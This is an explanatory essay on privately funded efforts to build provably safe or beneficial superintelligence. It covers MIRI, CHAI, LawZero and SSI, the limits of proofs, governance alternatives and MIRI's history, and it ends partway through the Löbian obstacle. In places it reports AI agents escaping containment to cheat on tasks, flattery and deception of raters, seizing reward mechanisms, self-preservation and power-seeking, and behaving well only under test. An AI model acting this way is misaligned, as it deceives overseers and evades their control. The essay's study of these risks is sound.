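# Private programmes to build provably safe or beneficial superintelligence

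## What is being attempted, and by whom?

Several privately funded organisations have set out to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people, with strong guarantees that it will be safe or beneficial. Some want those guarantees to be mathematical proofs. The organisations range from a small nonprofit founded in 2000 to a company that has raised billions of dollars since 2024.

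These programmes aim to build superintelligence, or to make it safe. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The press tends to use the word more loosely. ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, a wire story from June 2024, described it as AI that is smarter than humans. That is a much lower bar, since a system could beat the average person at most tasks and still fall short of the best physicist or negotiator.

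No lab has publicly demonstrated a superintelligence, but as of December 2026 the prospect no longer looks remote. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra and announced the start of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Newer models have already overtaken it. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The US government has also begun to treat some models as security risks. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to release an earlier model only to trusted partners at first, to allow time to assess its capabilities. It had already asked Anthropic, another frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI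 models), to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities.

### Goals nobody chose

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its designers or users intend. The problem is most serious for agents, systems that choose actions to achieve goals. A chess program is a narrow agent, while a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again is a much broader one.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio looks to training to explain why such a system would pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, founded one of the private programmes, and his essay followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks. A model first learns to imitate a huge body of human writing. The people who wrote that text had goals, so the patterns the model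 learns carry traces of those goals. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network step by step, through trial and error, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Part of the score comes from human raters, or from other AI systems that predict what the raters would like. Approval is a vague target. Flattery often scores better than the truth, and raters cannot mark down a deception they never notice.

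The last step in the argument is that an agent is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, learns more about its surroundings and gains control over them. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and an agent can come to pursue them even if no designer put them there. Bengio presents all this as a set of hypotheses and adds that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand. The argument requires only that the system behave as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded.

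Better instructions would help only in part. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways one can fail. The designers may write down something other than what they meant, or they may write down exactly what they meant and still get a system that has learned something else, such as to seize control of the mechanism that gives out the reward. Neither failure matters much in a weak system, but in a conflict of interests the more intelligent side has a large advantage. The paper compares people facing a misaligned superintelligence to a chess novice playing a grandmaster.

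### What a proof is

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but people have to observe the world to find out whether those assumptions are true.

Suppose an engineer proves in 1960 that a road bridge will stand as long as the steel keeps its rated strength and the load on the deck stays below 200 tonnes. Forty years later, lorries are heavier, and a traffic jam along the whole span puts 260 tonnes on the bridge, which collapses. The proof is still correct, but it only covered loads below 200 tonnes.

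If a proof shows that the chance of some harm is at most ε while its assumptions hold, and the chance that the assumptions fail is δ, then the overall chance of harm is at most ε + δ. With ε at one in a million and δ at one in twenty, that bound is just over 5%, almost all of it from the chance that the assumptions fail. Tightening the proof to one in a billion would barely lower it. Getting a better guarantee would require learning more about whether the assumptions hold.

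About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, though better steel and regular inspection presumably helped too. Still, the comparison fairly describes what advocates of proof want for AI, a field they think is where bridge building was in the 1870s.

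The comparison also makes proving an AI safe look easier than it is, in two respects. Everybody agrees on what it means for a bridge to fall down, but a proof that an AI will never harm anyone needs mathematical definitions of "harm" and "cause", and the same paper concedes that neither is easy to supply in general. Traffic on a bridge also changes slowly, for reasons unrelated to the bridge, whereas a powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations through its own use, so the paper recommends assuming from the start that conditions will drift away from those of the test. This is why a safety proof for an AI needs, besides a specification, a world model (a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts) and a verifier (a procedure that checks the system against both and issues a proof or a bound).

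### Four kinds of safety claim

People often call an AI "safe" without saying which of four quite different claims they are making.

The most common claim is that somebody tested the system and found it safe. Testing finds real faults, which developers then fix, but it can miss others. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues note, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one in a million miles. At 95% confidence, the bound is weaker, about three in a million. Both figures depend on the roads staying similar. If human drivers learn that the cars always give way and start cutting in front of them, the earlier record is no longer a good guide to the failure rate. A very capable AI, unlike a car, may also pick up on features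 that occur only in tests, and behave well only when they are present.

Another kind of claim is that a system is safe because there are good reasons to think so. Engineers call a detailed set of such reasons a safety case. It can be anything from a page of prose to a long technical argument with definitions and theorems, and the vocabulary used for the more technical ones can be ambiguous. On his personal website, Bengio summarises research that offers a "formal safety argument" for a system trained only to make predictions. The next sentence of the summary accurately begins "We argue". An argument can be formal in most of its steps and still depend on a judgement call at one of them, in which case its conclusion is no stronger than that judgement.

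A system is provably safe if a proof shows that, under listed assumptions, a stated harm cannot happen or is less likely than a stated bound. In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, the strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets its specification for every possible input. A reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker but may be good enough. They also accept an estimate of that limit that converges with more computing time. Buyers should probably be wary of this last kind, because the estimate can still be badly wrong when somebody has to decide whether to switch the system on.

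An AI is provably beneficial if a proof shows that the people it serves can expect to be better off with it, provided that listed assumptions hold. "Expect" here refers to an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Provable benefit and provable safety do not imply each other. For example, an AI that refuses every request will satisfy most specifications that consist of prohibitions, but it helps nobody. Conversely, an AI that brings large gains 999 times in a thousand and causes a serious accident once might leave its users better off on average, but it would fail a safety requirement that limits the chance of such an accident to one in a million.

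### The main programmes

Four programmes have done most to define the field.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 as an American nonprofit, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It came to promise the mathematical groundwork for a superintelligence that would stay friendly to people.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and the co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 as a research centre of the University of California, Berkeley. Its aim is provably beneficial AI, and its best-known idea is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine serves a person while remaining unsure what that person wants.
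- Bengio launched LawZero in Montréal in June 2025 as a nonprofit. Its launch announcement, LawZero (2025), promises AI that is "safe-by-design", built around Scientist AI, a design for an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own.
- Ilya Sutskever, previously chief scientist at OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, as an American company. It promised a straight shot, meaning a plan to release nothing until a safe superintelligence is ready.

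The programmes do not all promise the same thing, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has not publicly promised proof. In its founding statement, it commits to making its systems more capable as fast as it can while always keeping safety ahead, and expects to do so through engineering and scientific breakthroughs. The statement does not contain the words "proof", "guarantee" or "verification". SSI had released no research in the two years up to August 2026, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, so there is no other work from which to infer its method. Its public position is a statement of intent and does not yet amount to any of the four claims. The company has published no test results or argument that an outsider could check.

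LawZero's launch announcement was also more modest than its reputation might suggest. In it, LawZero aimed to reduce the likelihood of known dangers and did not mention proof. Bengio and colleagues set out the formal ambitions in their published research on Scientist AI. Only Yudkowsky's and Russell's programmes put mathematics at the centre of their publicly stated aims.

### What counts as private

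A private programme is a research effort run outside government and funded mainly by donors, investors or its own revenue. The frontier labs also fit this definition, and OpenAI and Anthropic both profess a public mission. But these labs sell general-purpose AI as well as working on its safety, whereas the four programmes above have safe or beneficial AI as their only stated purpose.

It is not always clear whether a programme counts as private. Russell's centre, for example, belongs to a public university but has relied heavily on philanthropic donors.

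At its launch, LawZero said it had chosen the nonprofit form "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", and it listed the donors who had funded its early phase, including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Fifteen months later, in September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. If the two governments pay close to that maximum, public money may well become the larger part of the budget, and LawZero would then be private only in the sense that no government runs it. Whether the nonprofit form still insulates it will depend on the conditions attached to the funding.

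SSI's founding statement uses the same metaphor, saying that its business model means safety, security and progress are "all insulated from short-term commercial ...". SSI has also raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and investors of such sums normally want a return at some point. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now backs both SSI and LawZero. On 27 July 2026 LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia. On the same day Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in SSI. Nvidia earns more when AI developers use more computing power, so it has a commercial reason to help both a charity and a start-up.

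People and ideas move between the private and public sectors as easily as money does. Russell and Bengio are among the seventeen co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the fullest joint statement of what a safety guarantee for AI would look like. Its first author, David Dalrymple, was then working for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

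## Why would anyone do this privately, and what are the alternatives?

Private money is not the only way to pay for such work, but the founders and supporters of private programmes have given five main reasons for going ahead without the state. Some of these are reasons to avoid the frontier labs, not the state. A researcher with good reasons to leave OpenAI might still do better in a government laboratory than in a start-up.

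### Freedom from product deadlines

A company that sells AI has to keep pace with its rivals' releases, which pushes it to accept risks and neglect unfamiliar ideas. An organisation with nothing to sell avoids that pressure, so it should be a better place to work on safety. Safe Superintelligence makes this argument in its founding statement, where it promises no distraction from "management overhead or product cycles". Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. Bengio makes a similar case in an open letter to the labs' employees, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), where he contrasts chief executives who face shareholders with LawZero, which has none.

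The claim about competition looks sound. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Bengio drew on conversations with people inside the leading companies. He thinks these companies put all their attention into small changes to the current approach, and that they have less attention to spare than money. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a lab that moved a fifth of its staff to an unproven method would fall behind its main competitor if the method failed. Bengio and Sutskever each run a competitor of sorts, so neither is neutral, but both know the labs well.

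An organisation with nothing to sell may still face pressure. Hetzner (2024) noted in Fortune that SSI's launch statement did not explain how the company would pay its bills and earn a return for investors. Seventeen months later Patel asked how SSI would make money, and Sutskever replied that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". Nonprofits have to satisfy donors instead of investors. All these organisations also face the same deadline, because a safe design is of little use if somebody else has already built an unsafe superintelligence.

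Patel also objected that releasing products helps make them safer. He argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He could not think of another branch of engineering that had become safer mainly through thinking about safety. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the only question is what to release first. He added that he now sees more value in releasing AI early and in steps, because people struggle to imagine powerful AI until they see it, and that this might change SSI's plans. This only partly answers Patel's objection, because if the first release is already superintelligent, engineers will not have had the low-stakes failures they usually learn from.

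### Speed compared with governments

In 2013 Yudkowsky explained the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, later the head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The argument assumes that the work must be finished before superintelligence arrives, that governments will act too late, and that a private group can start at once.

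Governments have since become more interested than Yudkowsky expected. According to MIRI (2024), the public and policymakers took arguments about extinction more seriously in 2023 than its staff had predicted, which helped persuade MIRI to put policy work ahead of research. Governments can also move fast once they are frightened, and Bengio gives the start of the pandemic as an example. Even so, he wrote in October 2026 that he did not believe sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time. He told 80,000 Hours that he had talked to at least a dozen governments in a year, and that their biggest mistake was to picture future AI as a slightly better version of today's AI.

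But a government that is slow to regulate may still provide funding quickly. At the time of that interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for far more, some of which Canada and Germany have since promised. Speed is therefore a good reason to start privately, but a much weaker reason to stay private. A private group also has no way to make anyone else wait until it has finished.

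### Insight from a small team

MIRI and Sutskever both think the field is short of ideas. If the main obstacle is that nobody understands the problem properly, a small private team could supply that understanding, provided that small groups are good at this kind of work and testing a new idea is fairly cheap.

MIRI (2018) describes its research as "deconfusion", by which it means learning to state a problem precisely. Its model is electromagnetism, where Michael Faraday filled journals with observations and James Clerk Maxwell later reduced the subject to a few equations that anyone could use. MIRI believes history shows that such advances regularly come from small communities and spread quickly once the concepts are clear. Sutskever points to how little computing power earlier breakthroughs needed. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed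 two graphics processors (the chips on which researchers train AI). The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models rest, used at most 64, which he estimated to be equivalent to about two of today's chips.

Those figures cover the first trial of the idea but leave out the later tests that persuaded the rest of the field to trust it. As Patel pointed out, the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing power, and a lab with fifty ideas needs a way to find out which of them is the next transformer. Sutskever accepted the history but said SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others. Whether a small programme can run such tests depends on how far it lags behind the frontier labs.

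Faraday's example is also subject to selection bias. People remember him because he was on to something, and nobody has counted the small groups that stayed confused. In 2020, MIRI judged that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". A reader who commented on MIRI's 2024 update thought this was weak evidence that the problem is hopeless, since perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity made the search pointless. That so few approaches have been tried seems a fair reason to fund more small teams, but not much reason to expect any particular one to succeed.

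MIRI's and Sutskever's arguments both predate the recent AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems. If machines can now supply insight, the frontier labs may get it first because they have the best machines. But it is easier to give a machine a well-stated conjecture than to work out what the conjecture should be, and MIRI thinks alignment is stuck on working out the conjecture.

### Secrecy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless somebody decided to release them. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to the question of how open such research should be.

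MIRI used two pieces of mathematics to explain its worry about publishing alignment research. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment insights are like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory. It cannot classify pictures of cats by itself, yet the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. An alignment insight like that might help anyone build more powerful AI, safe or not. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find, and nobody can take back a published idea, so it concluded that it should keep its results to itself for a while, possibly a long one.

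It also gave a psychological reason. Its researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. The evidence is a few people's accounts of their own thinking, with no comparison group, but the claim is plausible.

The policy prevents outsiders from building on secret work or finding the mistakes in it. MIRI admitted that the policy would make collaboration harder. It also conceded that leaks matter less if AGI is close, because there would be little time for anyone to use an insight about alignment to build more powerful systems. By that reasoning, the case for secrecy is probably weaker in 2026 than in 2018.

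Nor does secrecy particularly favour private groups. A state can classify research and imprison people who leak it, yet secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, still reached the Soviet Union. A charity has only employment contracts and the goodwill of its staff to prevent leaks. If anything, the need for secrecy is a reason to prefer closed institutions, including government ones, to universities.

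### Demonstration

Bengio expects LawZero to build a small working example that persuades the labs to adopt its method and pay for the full-sized version. He does not expect it to outspend them. The argument has three parts: the labs ignore his approach because they are preoccupied with competition, not because they have examined it and found it flawed; a modest experiment could change their minds; and what works in a small model will work in a large one.

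Bengio described two experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would use its own method to train a model with fewer than about ten billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) from scratch, and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would partially retrain a larger existing model. The larger model would be more useful and impressive, and so more likely to win over companies, but partial retraining would lose the mathematical guarantee. Bengio thinks it would probably be fine anyway.

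The result is also hard to measure. LawZero has found that most freely downloadable models score worse on standard tests after almost any retraining, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A lower score might therefore come from the safety method or from the loss of that close fit.

Wiblin said that if Scientist AI made models more capable, as Bengio expects, he would expect AI companies to be investing in it already. Bengio answered that they did not understand the method, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. Wiblin then wondered whether the companies were moving too fast to notice even a good result, and Bengio agreed that they might not pay attention. He hopes that strong evidence, together with public pressure and the threat of legal liability, would get them to look at it.

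Yudkowsky had rejected this route in 2013. He had little hope that a careless project on the brink of building AGI could be handed results that would make its system safe, because he thought safety had to shape the design from the beginning. Steinhardt disagreed, arguing that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later a developer can add it to a system. Bengio wants to reuse most of the labs' existing data and techniques, so he is relying on Steinhardt being at least partly right. A filter attached to a finished system would fit easily into current practice, but Yudkowsky's doubt still has force when a company must train a large model from scratch under new rules, which requires much more of it.

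### Showing the method and hiding it

A programme cannot get the full benefit of both keeping its method secret and demonstrating that it works. To persuade a rival that the method works, it has to let the rival examine it, and the rival can then copy whichever parts it likes. A company can demonstrate a product without revealing how it was made, but the conflict is sharpest for a programme that offers proofs, because a rival has to be able to check a proof's steps and assumptions to be convinced by it.

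Scientist AI is an example of the kind of idea MIRI was afraid to publish, one that could improve both safety and capability. Bengio expects it to reason better than current models, as well as more honestly. A lab could take the better reasoning and leave out the restrictions that slow the system down.

Hiding the method while showing the result would help only a little. Patel suggested that a successful new product would teach other companies how to make one. Sutskever thought it would show them only that something different was possible, "and that is information", and that they would then start looking for it.

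Selective sharing is the usual compromise. MIRI wanted to keep the option of giving results to groups that took security seriously. Bengio says in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that LawZero's board should help choose collaborators and decide how to share its work. This may work for a while, but a cautious programme has the least reason to trust the developers in the fastest race, who most need persuading.

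### Deciding for everyone

All five arguments concern what a private group can accomplish, and none establishes its right to build superintelligence. Superintelligence would affect everyone alive, and people generally ought to have some say in decisions that put their lives at risk. Nobody elected a private laboratory, and those affected cannot vote it out. On this view, it has no right to make the decision, however good its intentions.

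In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio complained that a small group in a handful of countries was making the choices, and insisted that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He was talking about the frontier labs, but the principle applies just as much to a charity in Montréal.

A mathematical guarantee would not remove the objection. If a proof puts the chance of catastrophe below one in 100,000, somebody still has to decide whether that is low enough. Bengio accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that the level of risk at which a safety filter should block an answer is a "normative choice" for society. Wiblin, who was interviewing him, thought something like 99% safety might do, since AI would also reduce other dangers. Bengio wanted 99.999%, though his figure covered only deception by the AI. The two share most of their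 worries, but the risks they first said they would accept differed by a factor of a thousand, which shows how hard the choice would be.

Even if a private group builds a superintelligence that reliably does what its owners ask, those owners may be able to outcompete every company and overpower most governments. A proof that the system obeys them makes this risk worse. Now that Bengio believes a technical solution exists, he considers an AI dictatorship the next biggest risk. Sutskever expects several such systems to appear at about the same time, which would spread the power out. He would also like some cap on the strongest of them, but is not sure how to impose one.

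Defenders of private programmes can answer that frontier labs are already making these choices, and that a safety-minded group that stands aside leaves them to less careful people, not to humanity as a whole. This is a serious reply, but every lab in the race can use it, and Bengio himself rejects it when the labs do. In his open letter he writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally.

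They can also answer that a government may be no safer. Bengio warns that the power of AI can corrupt a single government too, and Wiblin observed that a company at least does not have its own military yet. An election gives a government some authority over its own citizens but none over foreigners, and the United States has about 4% of the world's population. I would not rely too heavily on this reply, however, because it weakens the government's claim without strengthening the private group's. Courts, elections and a free press can sometimes stop a government, but fewer things can stop a private group that holds a superintelligence. LawZero's board is meant to keep its work from becoming "a tool of domination", but a board can restrain a group only while the people who control the system respect its decisions.

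The objection matters more for a group that trains a superintelligence and switches it on, because that decides for everybody, than for a team that only publishes theorems. SSI's stated aim is to build a superintelligence.

### One government's project

The most direct alternative is a state programme, for which the usual model is the Manhattan Project. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) expands on his call for a response on that scale, made at a policy summit in Ottawa in November. A large state can raise the money, protect secrets better than a charity and, unlike any private group, order its domestic competitors to stop.

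A national project might not make safety its priority, though. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A project run by people who hold that view would probably aim to win the AI race.

Rival states would also probably respond with projects of their own. The early nuclear arms race is a discouraging precedent for hopes that the winner would share control afterwards. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put them under international control. Bengio writes in his open letter that the plan failed within a year because neither side would be the first to leave the race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

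### A coalition of governments

Bengio's preferred answer to the problem of legitimacy is a coalition of countries. As he described it to 80,000 Hours, they would agree by treaty to develop AI safely, for the benefit of humanity and without trying to dominate one another. They would fund the most advanced systems. Companies could help build them, but the governments would make the decisions together. The treaty would include ways for members to check on each other, so it could work without much trust. If ten governments shared control, one bad member could not easily take over. Bengio would start with democracies and hopes the coalition would eventually include every country, democratic or not.

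He also thinks safety would give the members something to bargain with, and he borrows a line from Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, that a country is either at the table or on the menu. Countries with more reliable AI could use it where others would not dare, such as in banks and armed forces.

A few pieces of this exist. Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI in early 2026, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes LawZero in its background notes. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more than the two countries have promised it. *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (Nichols, June 2026) reported that some experts thought Canada could lead such a coalition. So far the governments have only paid for a nonprofit's research, which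 is still a long way from jointly controlling a superintelligence.

Wiblin objected that twenty governments could combine to oppress everyone else, or that one of them could seize control later. He also objected that their leaders might not represent their own people and could use the technology against them. Bengio replied that the founding agreement must be clear about its mission and that democracies should set the rules before others join, though he did not claim that this would guarantee anything. His reply helps with the choice of members, but barely addresses what the others could do if a government broke the agreement while the AI was running on computers in its territory.

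The plan also has to work without the countries that have the leading labs, at least to begin with. Nichols reported that experts and policymakers privately feared the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned at the Security Council against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology. He may have meant an American bloc, but a club of democracies could easily draw the same complaint. Canada and its partners also could not expect to beat the big American labs with the same methods, so they would need better ones. The coalition therefore depends on a scientific bet much like LawZero's, and if Scientist AI disappoints, the members would have a treaty with little to offer outsiders.

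### An international halt

MIRI now urges the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands (MIRI, 2024). It thinks alignment research is very unlikely to advance fast enough, and expects that losing control of such systems would lead to human extinction. It wants the halt to end eventually, and says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

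The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for something similar on less pessimistic grounds. Its signatories, who include Bengio and Russell, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Believing that nobody has shown the work to be safe, and that the public should have a say, is enough to support the ban, even for someone who doesn't think disaster is likely. The demand for public support also addresses the objection from legitimacy more directly than any plan to build superintelligence well.

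Enforcement is the hardest part, because China and the United States would each need to know that the other had really stopped. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that many people think changes to software or even hardware could make checks on this reliable, but that too few researchers are working on it. A halt would also need a rule for ending it, and MIRI concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to resume. One proposal from its staff is to improve human intelligence first, which would avoid that judgement. If governments will not agree to stop, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide they must. MIRI describes policy work as very unlikely to save humanity, but more promising than any other plan it knows.

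The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 showed how far apart governments were. Kratsios rejected both a pause and any "new global governance structure". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance, but ABC News reports that Fu defended each country's freedom to choose its own AI and urged the others to promote open-source models. Open-source models would make a halt harder to enforce, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Altman and Amodei also asked for safeguards, and said that no one company or country should hold all the power. In October, 400 scientists, including Bengio, called for an international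 AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Standards and a regulator are much easier to agree on than a halt, and they would allow the race to continue under rules.

A halt would not necessarily end the private programmes. The Statement's ban would end only when scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely, and someone would have to do the research needed to reach that agreement. MIRI's work on theorems and LawZero's work on small models could probably continue under such a ban, but SSI's attempt to build superintelligence directly could not.

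## What did the first private programme try, and why did it change course?

MIRI, which now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, set out in 2000 to build it as fast as possible. Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on the assumption that a machine more intelligent than people would also be more moral, and so would treat them well. When he examined that assumption properly, he decided it was completely wrong. According to MIRI, the institute turned around 2003 to what he called the Friendly AI problem, an early name for alignment.

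The new plan was for a small team of unusually able people to work out how an AI could keep good goals while rewriting itself into something far more intelligent, and perhaps to build such an AI. But from about 2006 to 2012 the institute did little of this and mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about extinction risks and clear thinking. Its best-known products were a long series of essays on rationality, an annual conference, and a Harry Potter story by Yudkowsky that attracted surprisingly many mathematicians.

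### Karnofsky's criticism

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long explanation of why he would not recommend the institute to donors.

Karnofsky first objected that the institute wanted to rely on a theory nobody could test. It hoped to write down a good goal, show that an AI would stick to it, and switch the AI on. He thought an AI built to maximise any goal would be extremely dangerous, even if careful people had approved the goal, because one mistake in the theory could be fatal. Ordinary software development, in which programmers build something, watch it fail and fix it, seemed safer to him. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and gave reasons to think it even harder. An AI might revise its picture of the world so thoroughly that its goal no longer referred to the same things. The human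 brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but there is no natural example of a mind that stably pursues a fixed set of preferences. Muehlhauser disagreed with Karnofsky about whether an easier approach would be enough.

Karnofsky suggested building a "tool" AI modelled on Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. He thought people could use a very capable tool to help solve the harder problem of building a safe agent. Yudkowsky replied that a tool could still be dangerous, because a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan can find one with disastrous side effects, whether it carries out the plan or prints it. A driver can compare a route with the road, but nobody could check every step of a superintelligence's plan to cure malaria, so people would end up following it on trust. Muehlhauser added that agents are powerful,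 so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

Later events supported each side on a different point. Yudkowsky guessed in 2013 that a question-answering system with no goals would take fifty years longer to develop than Friendly AI. Language models that answer questions arrived within a decade, though he could fairly reply that they are not free of goals. Companies then let these models run programs and act on their own, much as Muehlhauser had feared. System administrators have long done the same with scripts, which at first only report a problem and are later allowed to fix it unsupervised once they have proved reliable.

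Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent enough for so large a mission, and Muehlhauser largely conceded this. Muehlhauser had joined as a researcher in September 2011 with no management experience and had become director soon afterwards. He was introducing basics such as a donor database and a strategic plan. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

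They disagreed more about how to judge the institute. Karnofsky had argued that its mission depended on a very specific story about the future, and that later technology might make its early theories irrelevant. Muehlhauser answered that the team's purpose was to become expert at telling which designs are dangerous, whatever they turned out to be. Karnofsky accepted that this weakened his objection but said it raised the standard of proof. Donors can check whether a group has solved a stated technical problem much more easily than whether it has become wise about AI in general.

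### The plan in 2013

In 2013 the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and made mathematics its main work, which gave outsiders more to check. By October it was writing up open problems and inviting mathematicians to workshops on them. That month Karnofsky, joined by Steinhardt and Amodei, continued the argument in person, in a conversation that Open Philanthropy later published.

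Yudkowsky told his visitors that finding the right goal would be about 10% of the work. The other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so rigorously that the goal kept working through every round of self-improvement. He wanted proofs about the part of the AI that rewrites the AI, not about the outside world, which is too uncertain for them. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the chance of at least one corruption in a thousand rewrites would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something at the core of the process that worked every time, as a valid proof does.

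According to the summary of the disagreements in MIRI (2014), Steinhardt thought logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, and that statistical ones could be very robust. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI that makes people smile. While it is weak, it can do so only by making them happy, and it passes 10,000 tests. Then it becomes powerful enough to cover the world with artificial smiling faces, and the tests turn out to have measured the wrong thing. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, since an AI clever enough to do that would surely know the difference between a smile and happiness. Yudkowsky agreed, but worried that the programmers would not know which of the two it was pursuing.

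Steinhardt said that an AI would have to learn what people want in order to predict them, but that nothing would automatically connect that knowledge to its actions. Yudkowsky thought the AI would more naturally learn what makes people approve, which includes all the ways of fooling them. Training rewards current chatbots for flattery, which is a mild version of that problem.

He was worse at predicting which technology would win. He suggested that neural networks had lost, but Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

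Karnofsky's main advice was to stop relying on a small team, because he thought the problem needed a whole academic field, something like string theory. Yudkowsky could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unfriendly one first. He also found it very hard to delegate parts of the problem. He estimated that MIRI had to do between half and four-fifths of the work on a problem before an academic could usefully take over. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics are good at turning a problem into mathematics once they understand it.

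### An agent that builds its successor

MIRI had stated one problem, which it called the Löbian obstacle, precisely enough to hand over to others. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes it at length. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors like itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent A controls a reservoir, and its goal G is that the dam never overflows. A takes an action only after proving that the action leads to G. Its proofs use a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ. Because proofs are strings of symbols, mathematicians can code them as numbers and express the same claim as a sentence within T, written □φ.

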